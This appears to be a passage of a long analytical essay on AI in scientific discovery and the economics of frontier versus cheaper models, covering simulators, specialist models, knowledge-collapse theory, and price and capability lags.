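Some of the most successful AI systems in science don't work with language. Melissa Du, a research engineer at Radical Numerics, distinguishes two kinds of model in *The Scientist and the Simulator*. A "scientist" reads papers, connects findings, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and general language models do this well. A "simulator" learns directly from data to predict how one part of the physical world will behave. Du thinks AI-driven science needs both, along with laboratories that can supply the data.

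Her examples of simulators all come from Google DeepMind. AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of over 200 million proteins, GNoME identified 2.2 million new crystal structures, and GraphCast, released in 2023, made more accurate weather forecasts than the leading European system. The older forecasting method takes hours on a supercomputer. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, so it is cheap to use, however much it cost to develop.

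Du explains that the kind of model that is useful depends on whether a short theory describes the subject. A physicist can predict how a gas behaves from its temperature and pressure, without following 10²⁵ separate molecules. Where a theory like this exists, a model can reason its way to an answer. A human cell has about 10 billion protein molecules, and it matters which ones they are, because a particular interaction can decide whether the cell becomes cancerous. Nobody has found a short list of quantities that summarizes all that detail, so a model has to learn from measurements. A frontier language model that has read every biology paper still lacks measurements that nobody has made.

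Simulators also depend on earlier science. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on the output of fifty years of physics-based weather modelling, and GNoME used an established method from quantum physics to evaluate its candidates. Du concludes that in each case the theory came first and the model learned to approximate it or speed it up. Simulators still produce new knowledge, since nobody knew the shapes of most of those proteins, but they are poor evidence that a cheap model can come up with a new theory.

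Frontier models may also be the best at building simulators. Du accepts that language models could build simulators or greatly speed up the work, but expects the two to remain different in their design and the data they need. If she is right, a weather service might need a frontier model for a few months to develop a small specialised model, then use the small model for every forecast.

### Ten thousand specialists

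Eric Drexler, who has long argued that advanced AI will consist of many separate services, makes a more general case for specialised models in AI Prospects' *Orchestrating Intelligence*. The cost of training a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it reads. To get the most from a training budget, developers increase both together, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size:

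cost ∝ parameters × tokens ∝ parameters²

A model one tenth the size therefore costs one hundredth as much to train. By this arithmetic, the budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. Drexler calculates that the smaller models could together store 10 to 100 times as much information, and would do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar once trained.

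He points out that many of the best specialised models are already small. When he wrote the essay in mid-2025, the strongest models for vision and speech recognition had about 2 billion parameters or fewer. A chemistry model called ether0 had 24 billion, while the strongest general models had hundreds of billions or trillions.

Drexler says his arithmetic counts only computation. Somebody also has to decide where a specialist model would be useful, collect its training data and judge its answers. The people who can do this are in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and few of them know how to train a model. Coordinating thousands of models also takes work. Drexler expects AI assistants to reduce both kinds of work.

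A further problem with the arithmetic is the supply of data. The square rule assumes that a smaller model is trained on proportionally less text. If the 500-billion-parameter model is trained on 10 trillion tokens, each 5-billion-parameter model needs only 100 billion, but all 10,000 of them need 1,000 trillion in total. Few branches of science have enough text or measurements to supply 100 billion tokens for their own model. The specialists could all be trained on the same general material, but then they would learn many of the same things, and their combined capacity would be much less than it appears. If each small model were trained on as much text as the large one, to make it as strong as possible, the same budget would cover only 100 of them instead of 10,000.

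Specialists may also miss connections between fields. The unit distance proof succeeded because the model applied number theory to geometry, and a model trained only on geometry would probably not have found this approach. Drexler's answer is to keep the large general models as "innovators and orchestrators" that choose which specialists to use. His example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. His argument therefore supports using cheap specialists alongside a frontier model rather than in place of one.

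### Waiting for checks and experiments

Stronger models can produce results faster than people can check them. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human has read". Price admits he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, so he and Barreto look for mathematicians to check them.

Proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle can remove much of this burden, but they can't show whether a result is new. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced what he and Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Finding that paper required searching old literature, which a small model with access to the right archive may do well.

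Delays are much longer in biology. Du writes that a single experiment can take months and cost millions of dollars, and that over 90% of drugs that work in mice fail in human trials. Suppose a project takes a year, with one month of thinking and eleven of experiments. A model that made the thinking instantaneous would shorten the project by only 8%. A model that still took a month to think, but chose experiments well enough to make half of them unnecessary, would shorten it by 46%. A frontier model's value to a laboratory therefore depends mostly on whether it chooses better experiments than a cheaper model would, and success in proving theorems is only indirect evidence of that.

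## Can discovery be separated from everyday use?

In practice, knowledge passes in both directions between the frontier models that make discoveries and the cheaper systems that apply them, but a divided arrangement only provides for passing it from research to use. Everyday systems affect which research is worth doing, and the people who use them produce some of the knowledge that research builds on. Separation is easiest in pure mathematics, where a proof doesn't depend on its eventual users. In medicine or engineering, a research lab that never learned how well its ideas worked in use would lose an important source of new problems.

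### Research that suits the tools

In *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, Gans (2025) places questions along a line, as the assignment model in *Genius on Demand* does, but asks which question a scientist should study next. Other people use the scientist's results to make decisions, with help from an AI tool. Because the tool belongs to those users, it corresponds to the everyday system when research and everyday work are divided between models. It can answer any question between two known answers if those answers are close enough together, but it can't help with questions beyond them.

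Suppose doctors know how a drug works at doses up to 50 mg, and a researcher is choosing a higher dose to test. Doctors will have to guess the effects of the doses in between, and their guesses are poor near the middle of a wide gap. In Gans's model, a test at a distance d from the highest known dose is worth

d − d²/(6q)

where q is again users' tolerance for error. An AI that can span the gap removes the second term, so the test is worth the full d. The table shows the researcher's best choice when q is 20 mg and research costs almost nothing. A value of 1 means that doctors can choose perfectly across 1 mg of the dose range.

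| Widest gap the AI can fill | Best dose to test next | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 110 mg | 30 |
| 20 mg | 110 mg | 30 |
| 40 mg | 90 mg | 40 |
| 80 mg | 130 mg | 80 |

The weakest AI doesn't change the researcher's choice, because a test close enough for that AI to be useful would be worth only 20. With the middle one, the researcher chooses a less ambitious test, since a modest test that doctors can make full use of is better than a bold one where they still have to guess. Only the strongest AI leads the researcher to choose a bolder test than they would have without AI.

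Gans states that the middle case arises only if research is cheap enough, but his formulas imply that it always arises. A test at the researcher's usual distance is worth more if the AI can span that distance. If the AI falls just short, the researcher can get its help by shortening the project slightly, which gives up very little. Researchers start shortening their projects once the AI can span half their usual distance if research is free, or about 44% of it if research is very expensive.

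Less ambitious research can be worth more. If the AI can span 40 mg, three tests 40 mg apart are worth 120 in total, while three tests 60 mg apart are worth 90. But Gans assumes the AI's ability stays fixed. If the AI later improved enough to span 60 mg, the tests 60 mg apart would be worth 180, and those 40 mg apart would still be worth 120. A researcher who expects everyday models to improve soon therefore has a reason to stay ambitious. Gans also finds that a funder who values later discoveries would still choose long steps after individual scientists had shortened theirs.

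A company that kept its best model for research and gave customers a mediocre one could therefore make its research programme more cautious. This applies only if the lab's income depends on what customers can do with its results, because Gans assumes that scientists are rewarded in proportion to how much they improve other people's decisions. A lab that proves theorems for prestige does not have this reason to be cautious.

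Everyday tools can also make unglamorous research more valuable. If doctors know a drug's effects at 10 mg and 50 mg, an AI that can only fill gaps of up to 25 mg can't estimate the effects of the doses in between. One test at 30 mg splits the range into two gaps of 20 mg, and the AI can then estimate the effects of any dose from 10 mg to 50 mg.

As evidence, Gans points to structural biology, where experimenters responded to AlphaFold by concentrating on large complexes and flexible proteins at the edge of what it can predict. That fits the case of a strong AI, but it doesn't show that a middling one has ever reduced scientists' ambition. Gans assumes an AI that can apply knowledge but not create it. That no longer describes frontier models, though it is still a reasonable description of a small model that answers routine questions.

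### When good advice discourages learning

Gans leaves discovery to scientists, but ordinary people also add to general knowledge when they learn how to do something. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens when AI gives people less reason to learn. An investor, for example, needs to know about shares and bonds in general and about their own circumstances, such as how much risk they can bear. Studying improves both kinds of knowledge at once. The general knowledge can help everyone, but people mainly consider their own benefit when they study.

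Accurate personal advice from an AI improves the investor's decisions today but weakens the reason to study. When many people study less, they add less to the common stock of general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes. In this model, advice about a person's circumstances is useless without general knowledge to apply it to. So a smaller stock also makes studying less rewarding, and people study even less.

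If X is the precision of general knowledge (one divided by the variance of its errors), the stock changes from one period to the next according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + what people add) + Σ²

where Σ² measures how much the world changes. Whether X can collapse to zero depends on how strongly people respond to weaker incentives. Let ε be the percentage by which they cut their effort when the reward for studying falls by 1%. A collapse can sustain itself only if ε is above 4.

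The number 4 comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to replace outdated knowledge. When X is small, the reward for studying is proportional to √X, so people's effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). The effort needed is proportional to X², and the two exponents are equal when ε = 4. If X falls to a hundredth of its former level, the effort needed falls to one ten-thousandth. With ε = 6, people's actual effort falls to a millionth, so knowledge keeps shrinking. With ε = 2, it falls only to a hundredth, and knowledge recovers.

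When ε is above 4, a community that starts with too little general knowledge loses it all, and more accurate AI raises the starting amount it needs to avoid this. Beyond a certain accuracy, every community loses all its general knowledge, however much it started with. When ε is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but no finite level of accuracy eliminates it.

In both cases, Acemoglu and colleagues find that a finite level of accuracy is best in the long run, assuming people begin with at least a rough idea of their own circumstances. Past that level, the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice. If a very large number of people pool what they learn, the best accuracy approaches ε/(ε + 1) of the level that causes complete collapse. With ε = 6, the best accuracy is about 86% of the collapse level, which leaves little room for error because nobody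 has measured that level.

The proposed remedy is for a regulator to limit accuracy by adding random noise to the AI's advice. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator first blocks the advice until people have rebuilt that knowledge, then allows advice up to the best level of accuracy. Blocking works only if people would have rebuilt the knowledge without AI. In the main model, better sharing of what people learn always helps, but with diminishing returns. In very large communities, doubling the level of accuracy at which general knowledge collapses requires roughly squaring the number of people who share knowledge, for example from a million to a trillion.

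The remedy resembles a rule that keeps everyday systems weaker than research ones, and it conflicts with Gans's finding that strong everyday systems encourage bold research. But limiting model size would be an unreliable way to apply the remedy, because the important factor in the collapse model is how much information the AI has about a person's circumstances. A small model with a patient's full medical records could give more accurate personal advice than a frontier model without them.

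Frontier research could also replace some of the lost learning. In an extension of the model, AI adds general knowledge without human effort, so the stock never reaches zero. Suppose Σ² is 1, so that X can't exceed 1, and people stop studying altogether. By the paper's formula, research that adds 0.1 each period would keep X at about 0.27, and research that adds 1 would keep it at about 0.62. This is some of the best theoretical support for a divided arrangement, since a productive lab could sustain a society where everyone else had stopped learning. That conclusion assumes the lab can discover the same things people used to learn from practice. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI-made knowledge most credible where a computer can check it, as in games and formal proofs.

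Their paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate ε for any occupation. They suggest that compulsory training makes doctors' effort less sensitive to incentives, which would protect medical knowledge. They support the first step of their argument with evidence that programmers ask and answer fewer questions on the website Stack Overflow because they use AI instead, and that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects ChatGPT handles well. Those studies show that people are using shared sources less, but not that the stock of useful knowledge has shrunk.

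### A narrower range of topics

Professional scientists have strong personal reasons to use AI, and these may conflict with the interests of science as a whole. The latest version of *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies this using 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

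Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior researchers who used it became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage in papers and citations when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared how widely batches of AI papers and other papers were spread. The median spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and the pattern held in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI study also cited one another 22% less. Scientists used AI mainly where data were plentiful, and AI use had little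 connection to a topic's popularity or funding priority.

This comparison of AI papers with other papers doesn't show how science as a whole changed after AI. A narrow set of extra papers would not change the overall range of science unless it drew researchers away from other topics. Under 1% of papers involved AI, so any effect on the whole was probably small over most of the period.

Most of the data also predate the generative AI era, which Hao and colleagues date from 2023. They describe their results for that era as preliminary. The methods scientists used most were older ones, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks for analysing images. These methods need large datasets, so researchers who use them tend to choose subjects that have them. Researchers using a language model that reasons from theory may favour different subjects. The study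 is therefore better evidence about specialised models like AlphaFold than about the frontier models of 2026.

Science was also changing before AI became common. Li, Lin and Wu (2024) report in *AI speeds up science, but scientists should guide its direction* that the share of papers that displaced older ideas fell from 50% in 1965 to 20% in 2020, while unusual combinations of existing ideas became more common. They blame how science is organised, and expect AI to speed up the trend unless that organisation changes.

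More data on familiar subjects may not lead to new concepts either. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, gives the example of William Farr, who mapped London's cholera deaths in 1849. Farr found that deaths fell with height above the Thames and blamed bad air, which he thought collected in low places. The real cause was contaminated water. An AI trained on his records could have predicted the next outbreak well, but it could not have found a microbe that nobody had recorded. Researchers needed microscopes and laboratory cultures to find it.

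### Many different researchers

Using several kinds of AI is one way to avoid a narrow search. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that major discoveries are more likely to come from groups of different AI systems than from a single extremely capable one. A varied group tries more approaches, and some members can take risks while others check the results carefully. One researcher would find it hard to do both.

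Variety also protects unpopular ideas. For decades most researchers believed stomach acid caused ulcers, and an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept working on the bacterial explanation, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published decisive evidence for it. Singer and Garzino Demo think a more uniform community might have dropped the idea completely.

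Sceptics argue that an AI trained on late nineteenth-century evidence would have concluded that powered flight was impossible. Singer and Garzino Demo reply that most engineers could be cautious as long as others, like the Wright brothers, were free to try. A research system could likewise include a few models that pursue unlikely ideas.

Telling one model to play several roles is not enough, in their view, because the model will have the same gaps in its knowledge when it criticises its own work. Developers can add some variety by making a model's answers more random or by giving each copy different instructions. Models with different training data or designs are the least likely to make the same mistakes.

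Several weaker models could together solve more problems than one frontier model if their failures are unrelated. Suppose a frontier model solves 10% of a set of hard problems, and all its copies fail on the same ones. Ten weaker models that each solve 5%, with unrelated failures, would together solve about 40%. If the weaker models all failed on the same problems, they would solve only 5%. The advantage also requires a way to recognise the right answer when one of the ten finds it.

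It is unclear how much today's models differ from one another. OpenAI and Anthropic got near-identical 3-SAT results, which may mean that their models approach problems in similar ways, or only that the problem was ready to be solved. Copies of a single model were enough for PSI's quantum proof. Singer and Garzino Demo rely on studies and mathematical models of human groups and do not test teams of AI systems. Djajadikerta suggests testing such teams by running separate populations of AI agents that differ in one respect, such as team size, and comparing what they discover.

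If Singer and Garzino Demo are right, there is still a case for using frontier models in research, but not for relying on a single one. Several frontier models from independent labs might provide enough variety. Cheap and specialised models would also be useful in research whenever they find things that the frontier models miss. A cautious manager (human or AI) could reject a strange idea before anyone had developed it, so Singer and Garzino Demo favour separate groups with different goals over a single hierarchy for the riskiest research.

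### What practitioners contribute

The economic historian Joel Mokyr shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on why growth became continuous after the Industrial Revolution. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (Nobel Prize, 2025) explains that he divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which describes why something works, and prescriptive knowledge, which describes how to make it work. Cunningham's distinction between creating and sharing knowledge is different, because either of Mokyr's kinds of knowledge can be new or old.

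Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors often knew that something worked but not why, so they struggled to improve it and wasted effort on impossible projects such as perpetual motion machines. Later, research on atmospheric pressure helped engineers improve the steam engine, and steelmakers benefited from learning how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron. In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr (2025) describes a loop in which science and technology advance each other.

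A divided arrangement could lose the return half of this loop. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by the blogger cpwalker, applies Mokyr's work to AI and describes the German "economic societies" of the eighteenth century. Their meetings let chemists explain to cloth dyers why an improved method worked, and hear in return about difficulties in the trade.

The same thing happened recently in engineering. In 2020, engineers at a Toyota research lab found that the solid material inside their experimental batteries was failing in a way that existing theory had not predicted. Pores formed at an internal boundary and started cracks. No frontier model could have learned about those pores from published papers. Researchers at Vanderbilt University used the finding to revise the theory, which gave battery engineers better design rules.

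Mokyr's history is about people and institutions, and it doesn't require the same person to do both research and practical work. Chemists, for example, did not have to become dyers. By the same reasoning, one model could do research and another everyday work if observations reliably passed between them. According to Nobel Prize, Mokyr's work suggests that AI could strengthen the loop between the two. cpwalker is less confident, because AI makes it easier for an engineer to learn theory but does not by itself send the engineer's unexpected findings back to a theorist.

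### Can a central lab collect the feedback?

Someone who favours dividing the work could accept all this and reply that a central lab can collect feedback from the systems it deploys. Companies already routinely use customers' ratings in training, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can see where the model fails, if its privacy terms allow. But a customer's rating shows only whether the customer liked the answer, and nobody could have learned from ratings why Toyota's batteries cracked.

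The reply is weaker when customers run models themselves. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers for privacy also keeps any surprising results there. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy too, and cpwalker points out that they are least likely to share failed experiments and odd results, which may be the most useful to science.

A drug industry project called MELLODDY offers a partial solution. Ten pharmaceutical companies used federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own data and passes on what the model has learned, but not the data. They drew on 2.6 billion confidential data points, and each company ended up with better predictions. Rivals can therefore learn from each other's private results, but better predictions fall short of a new theory, and the companies had to agree on the arrangement beforehand.

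Public archives have a stronger record. Companies and universities have contributed more than 220,000 protein structures to the Protein Data Bank, and AlphaFold learned to predict new structures from known ones like these. A central lab made a major advance with results that thousands of other people had collected, though they collected them through deliberate experiments, not as a by-product of everyday work.

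For everyday work, cpwalker suggests copying the way doctors report unexpected reactions to medicines. A central office would gather unexpected results from many users and pass any pattern to researchers. But it is hard to tell a real surprise from a mistake. If an automated tool predicts that a battery material will work and the material fails, the theory may be incomplete, the model may have been wrong, or a sensor may have been faulty. Users become less able to judge which explanation is right as the tool does more of their work.

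A weak everyday model makes this sorting harder. If one test in 10,000 reveals something new and the model makes a wrong prediction in 2% of the others, there will be about 200 false surprises for each real one. At a 5% error rate, there will be about 500. A lab could look for failures that recur at many sites, but a company that saves money on its everyday model may spend some of the savings investigating false surprises.

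In the collapse model, Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an AI that helps people pool what they know, which is close to what a central lab would do. General knowledge still shrinks towards zero as advice becomes more accurate, unless pooling improves extremely quickly. With ε = 6, the effective number of people who share knowledge would have to grow about twentyfold for each unit of precision the AI gains. One unit is roughly enough to raise a person's chance of judging their own circumstances well from 68% to 84%. Pooling is a poor substitute for learning because it can collect only what people have learned. Machine records, such as sensor readings and failed test runs, are a more promising source of knowledge because they accumulate whether or not anybody is studying.

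## How long do the gaps in price and capability last?

If recent trends continue, an ability that only frontier models have today will reach open-weight models in about half a year, and within a year it will typically cost between a fifth and a tenth as much. A company that divides its work between strong and cheap models therefore has to revise that division often. Frontier models are not getting cheaper to run, and their developers need large sales to cover the cost of training them, so a government that reserved the strongest models for research would have to find other money to pay for them.

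### Diminishing returns

The main theoretical argument for a shrinking gap comes from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), a paper from MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics of computing. The paper compares two developers. The first, which makes the "meek" models, can never spend more than $1,000 on training a model. The second starts with the same budget but multiplies it by 3.57 every year.

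Gundlach and colleagues measure each model by its loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token of a text. If training uses C calculations, the loss is roughly

1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No model can get its loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times as much computation removes only 30% of the loss above that level.

Both developers benefit from progress elsewhere. Better chips give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better training methods make each calculation worth 2.8 times as much. The fixed budget therefore buys 3.9 times as much effective computation every year, and the growing budget 14 times as much. The reducible part of the loss is 0.85 at the start, so the gap after t years is

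0.85 × (0.81ᵗ − 0.66ᵗ)

This gap rises to 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 by year 10 and 0.01 by year 20. In *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, Murray puts the peak at about five years, but the paper's formula and numbers give 3.3. Using an older estimate of how loss falls with computation would move the peak to about year 10, so the timing of the peak is much less certain than the eventual decline.

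The lag can grow even as the gap in loss shrinks. In this model, the meek developer, whose budget is fixed, follows the same path as its rival, whose budget grows, but at 52% of the speed. After 10 years it is where its rival was after 5.2, and after 20 years it is almost 10 years behind. Real open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier. Their developers are probably doing things the meek developer can't, such as raising their budgets or learning from frontier models' outputs.

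The argument is stronger for people who run models without training them. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who can pay only one cent per million tokens, and estimate from price trends that the size of model this user can afford grows ninefold a year. Training computation rises with the square of a model's size, as in Drexler's arithmetic, and better training methods add a factor of 2.8 a year. The user's model therefore improves as if its training computation grew 227-fold a year (9² × 2.8), compared with 14-fold at the frontier. A user whose model started with a thousandth of the frontier's computation would catch up in 2.5 years. Even if the affordable size grew only 2.3-fold a year, the user would eventually catch up. But the calculation assumes that distillation or similar methods can fit a large model's ability into a smaller one, so somebody has to train the large model first.

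### Does a small gap in loss matter?

Two models with a small difference in loss may differ greatly in the work they can finish, which is what users want. Gundlach and colleagues accept that their argument may fail for models that learn from their own trial and error, or that compete against each other. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score, because both models approach that maximum. On measures without a maximum, the gap persists unless the measure rises extremely slowly with computation.

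One such measure is the length of task a model can complete. When errors are rare, the error rate is roughly proportional to the reducible part of the loss, so halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computation. The table applies this to the two developers, on the assumption that both models start by getting one step in ten wrong and that a single wrong step ruins the task.

| Year | Growing budget | Gap in loss | Success per step (fixed / growing budget) | Steps in a job finished half the time (fixed / growing budget) |
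|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | 90% / 90% | 7 / 7 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 96.5% / 98.7% | 20 / 53 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 98.8% / 99.83% | 57 / 414 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 99.6% / 99.98% | 166 / 3,200 |

By year 15 the two models are almost equally reliable on a single step, yet the second developer's model can finish jobs 19 times as long. No company could keep multiplying its budget at this rate for much longer. Gundlach and colleagues find that a slowdown in spending would hardly change the gap in loss. If the second developer's budget stopped growing in year 15, its model's lead in task length would stay at 19 times.

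Whether a cheap model catches up therefore depends on what its user needs. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a chess program on a budget phone can now beat a world champion, so a person looking for a strong opponent gains nothing from a better program. A better program still helps when two programs play each other, because the stronger one tends to win. A lot of office work has a limit, since a model that reliably reads the date on an invoice can't do that job any better. But a proof can be any length, and credit for a theorem goes to whoever proves it first, even if everyone else could have proved it a month later.

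Some office work has no such limit either. In year 10, the meek model makes 12 errors per 1,000 steps and its rival makes fewer than 2, which matters wherever mistakes are expensive.

### How fast an ability gets cheaper

A given level of ability cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as a year earlier, according to CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*. In it, Benjamin Dichter traced the lowest cost per task at which any model reached each score on an Artificial Analysis index that combines nine tests. For one score, that cost fell from $1.22 in February to $0.022 in August. Dichter's company wanted a model to read about 10,000 papers and identify those that reused data from a public archive. This cost a little over $100 in August and would have cost several thousand in March.

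Other studies suggest that a thirtyfold fall is typical only of abilities that were recently at the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used archived Artificial Analysis prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. On a set of hard science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for scores in the highest band but only 1.7-fold for scores in the lowest.

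Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and level of performance, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Its figures are higher partly because it measured the price per token, and newer models often use more tokens per answer. Dichter's 56-fold drop in six months is a poor basis for a long-term forecast, because prices seem to fall fastest soon after an ability first appears.

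Part of the decline in prices should continue even if price wars end. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, where competition keeps profit margins thin, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. They found that better methods alone reduced costs about threefold a year.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models became larger and reasoned for longer. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Mingdeng Du, 2026) finds a similar split in token prices. Prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, while flagship prices show almost no trend.

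At these rates, a task that costs $1 on today's frontier model would cost 10 to 20 cents in a year, but running the new frontier model would cost $3 to $18. Frontier models remain much more expensive than small ones, even though the price of any given ability falls quickly. Some of the frontier's progress also comes from spending more. On the science questions, scores improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant.

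### How far behind are open-weight and local models?

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for open-weight models covers January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model passes if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months.

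yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found a shorter lag with the Artificial Analysis index. In June the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. But it scored 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how models performed on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated attacks on company networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, trailed the frontier by four months on the short tasks and by just under seven months on a 32-step attack. Open-weight models had trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

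Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives two newer estimates, one for hacking and one for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. In an older estimate for consumer hardware, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

| Date | Models | Test | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Fit on one gaming chip | General | 6–12 months | Epoch AI |
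| May 2026 | Open-weight | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Open-weight | General | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| July 2026 | Open-weight | Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Open-weight | Furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Open-weight | Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The most recent lags are among the longest, but they come from narrower tests, so they don't establish that open-weight models are falling further behind. The true gap is probably somewhat larger than the general estimates. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models.

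Moonshot announced Kimi K3 only five weeks after Claude Fable 5's release. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. But K3 is huge, and few offices could run it.

Models that run on smaller machines have improved too. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The top score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, even though the most expensive MacBook Pro still had 128 gigabytes.

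The saving from waiting a few months varies a lot. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model of similar skill released five months later. Replacing Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2 saved much less, cutting the cost from $15.17 to $6.12.

### How ability passes to smaller models

To distil a large "teacher" model, developers have it write worked answers and train a smaller model to predict them token by token. A developer that owns the teacher can also use the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Distillation helps most on problems the small model rarely solves. If the small model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, trial and error gives it one good example to learn from, while a teacher that succeeds half the time produces 500 in the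 same number of attempts.

Smaller models may not gain all of this ability. Epoch AI observes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so prices at a fixed benchmark score may make the ability look cheaper than it is. Epoch AI also thinks models below some minimum size will never be strong general agents, however developers distil them.

If companies stopped training frontier models, cheap models would keep improving for a while. Models that run on consumer hardware might have up to a year of frontier progress to catch up on, and better methods would continue to lower costs. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. He suggests that developers might do better to shrink models that are already good enough than to build larger ones.

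Small models can also learn without a stronger model where a program can check their answers, as the open-weight model in TTT-Discover did. But without new frontier models, they would eventually have no stronger model to learn from in subjects such as law, where no program can reliably check an answer. They could still apply the abilities they already had, but they would gain new abilities more slowly.

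### Who pays for the frontier?

In June 2026, after the US government had restricted access to new models, the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball warned that such restrictions threaten the income that pays for the models. Ball argues that developers recover a significant part of their training costs in the few months after a model's broad release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay costs them money (quoted in Willison, 2026). He adds that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred government-approved companies.

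Raffel cites leaked documents that suggest OpenAI's training costs are around $10 billion. If a company had to recover that much during a four-month lead, each week of delay would cost it about $580 million. If it had only 100 customers, each customer would have to pay $100 million on top of the cost of running the model.

Data from Ramp, which handles corporate spending, suggest that a new model may bring in less revenue than Ball's argument implies. Claude Fable 5 was the best model on sale in July, but Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that it accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on its models. Some of the other Anthropic models that made up the rest, such as Opus, were also near the frontier, so the data weaken Ball's claim about the newest model more than his general point about strong models.

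Frontier models' share fell from 53% to 45% in August. Big Technology describes this as a fall in spending, but Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gives the figures as shares of tokens, and Fortune (2026) also reports them as usage. The difference matters because frontier tokens usually cost more. Fable 5's figures imply that its tokens cost about twice as much as Anthropic's other tokens. If all frontier models had the same price gap, their share of spending would have fallen from about 69% to 62%. However, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending.

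The 45% share was also higher than at the start of July, so two months of figures don't establish a lasting decline. Still, Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, has heard from businesses that now make cheaper models the default for all staff. Few of these businesses are turning to open-weight models, as only 6.4% of businesses that pay for AI use the platforms that offer such models.

In the following months, customers used more AI without paying much more for it. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that spending on tokens barely grew in August and September, even though volumes rose. In October alone, the average price per token fell 21% while AI spending rose 1.65%, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). If both figures cover the same purchases, customers bought about 29% more tokens.

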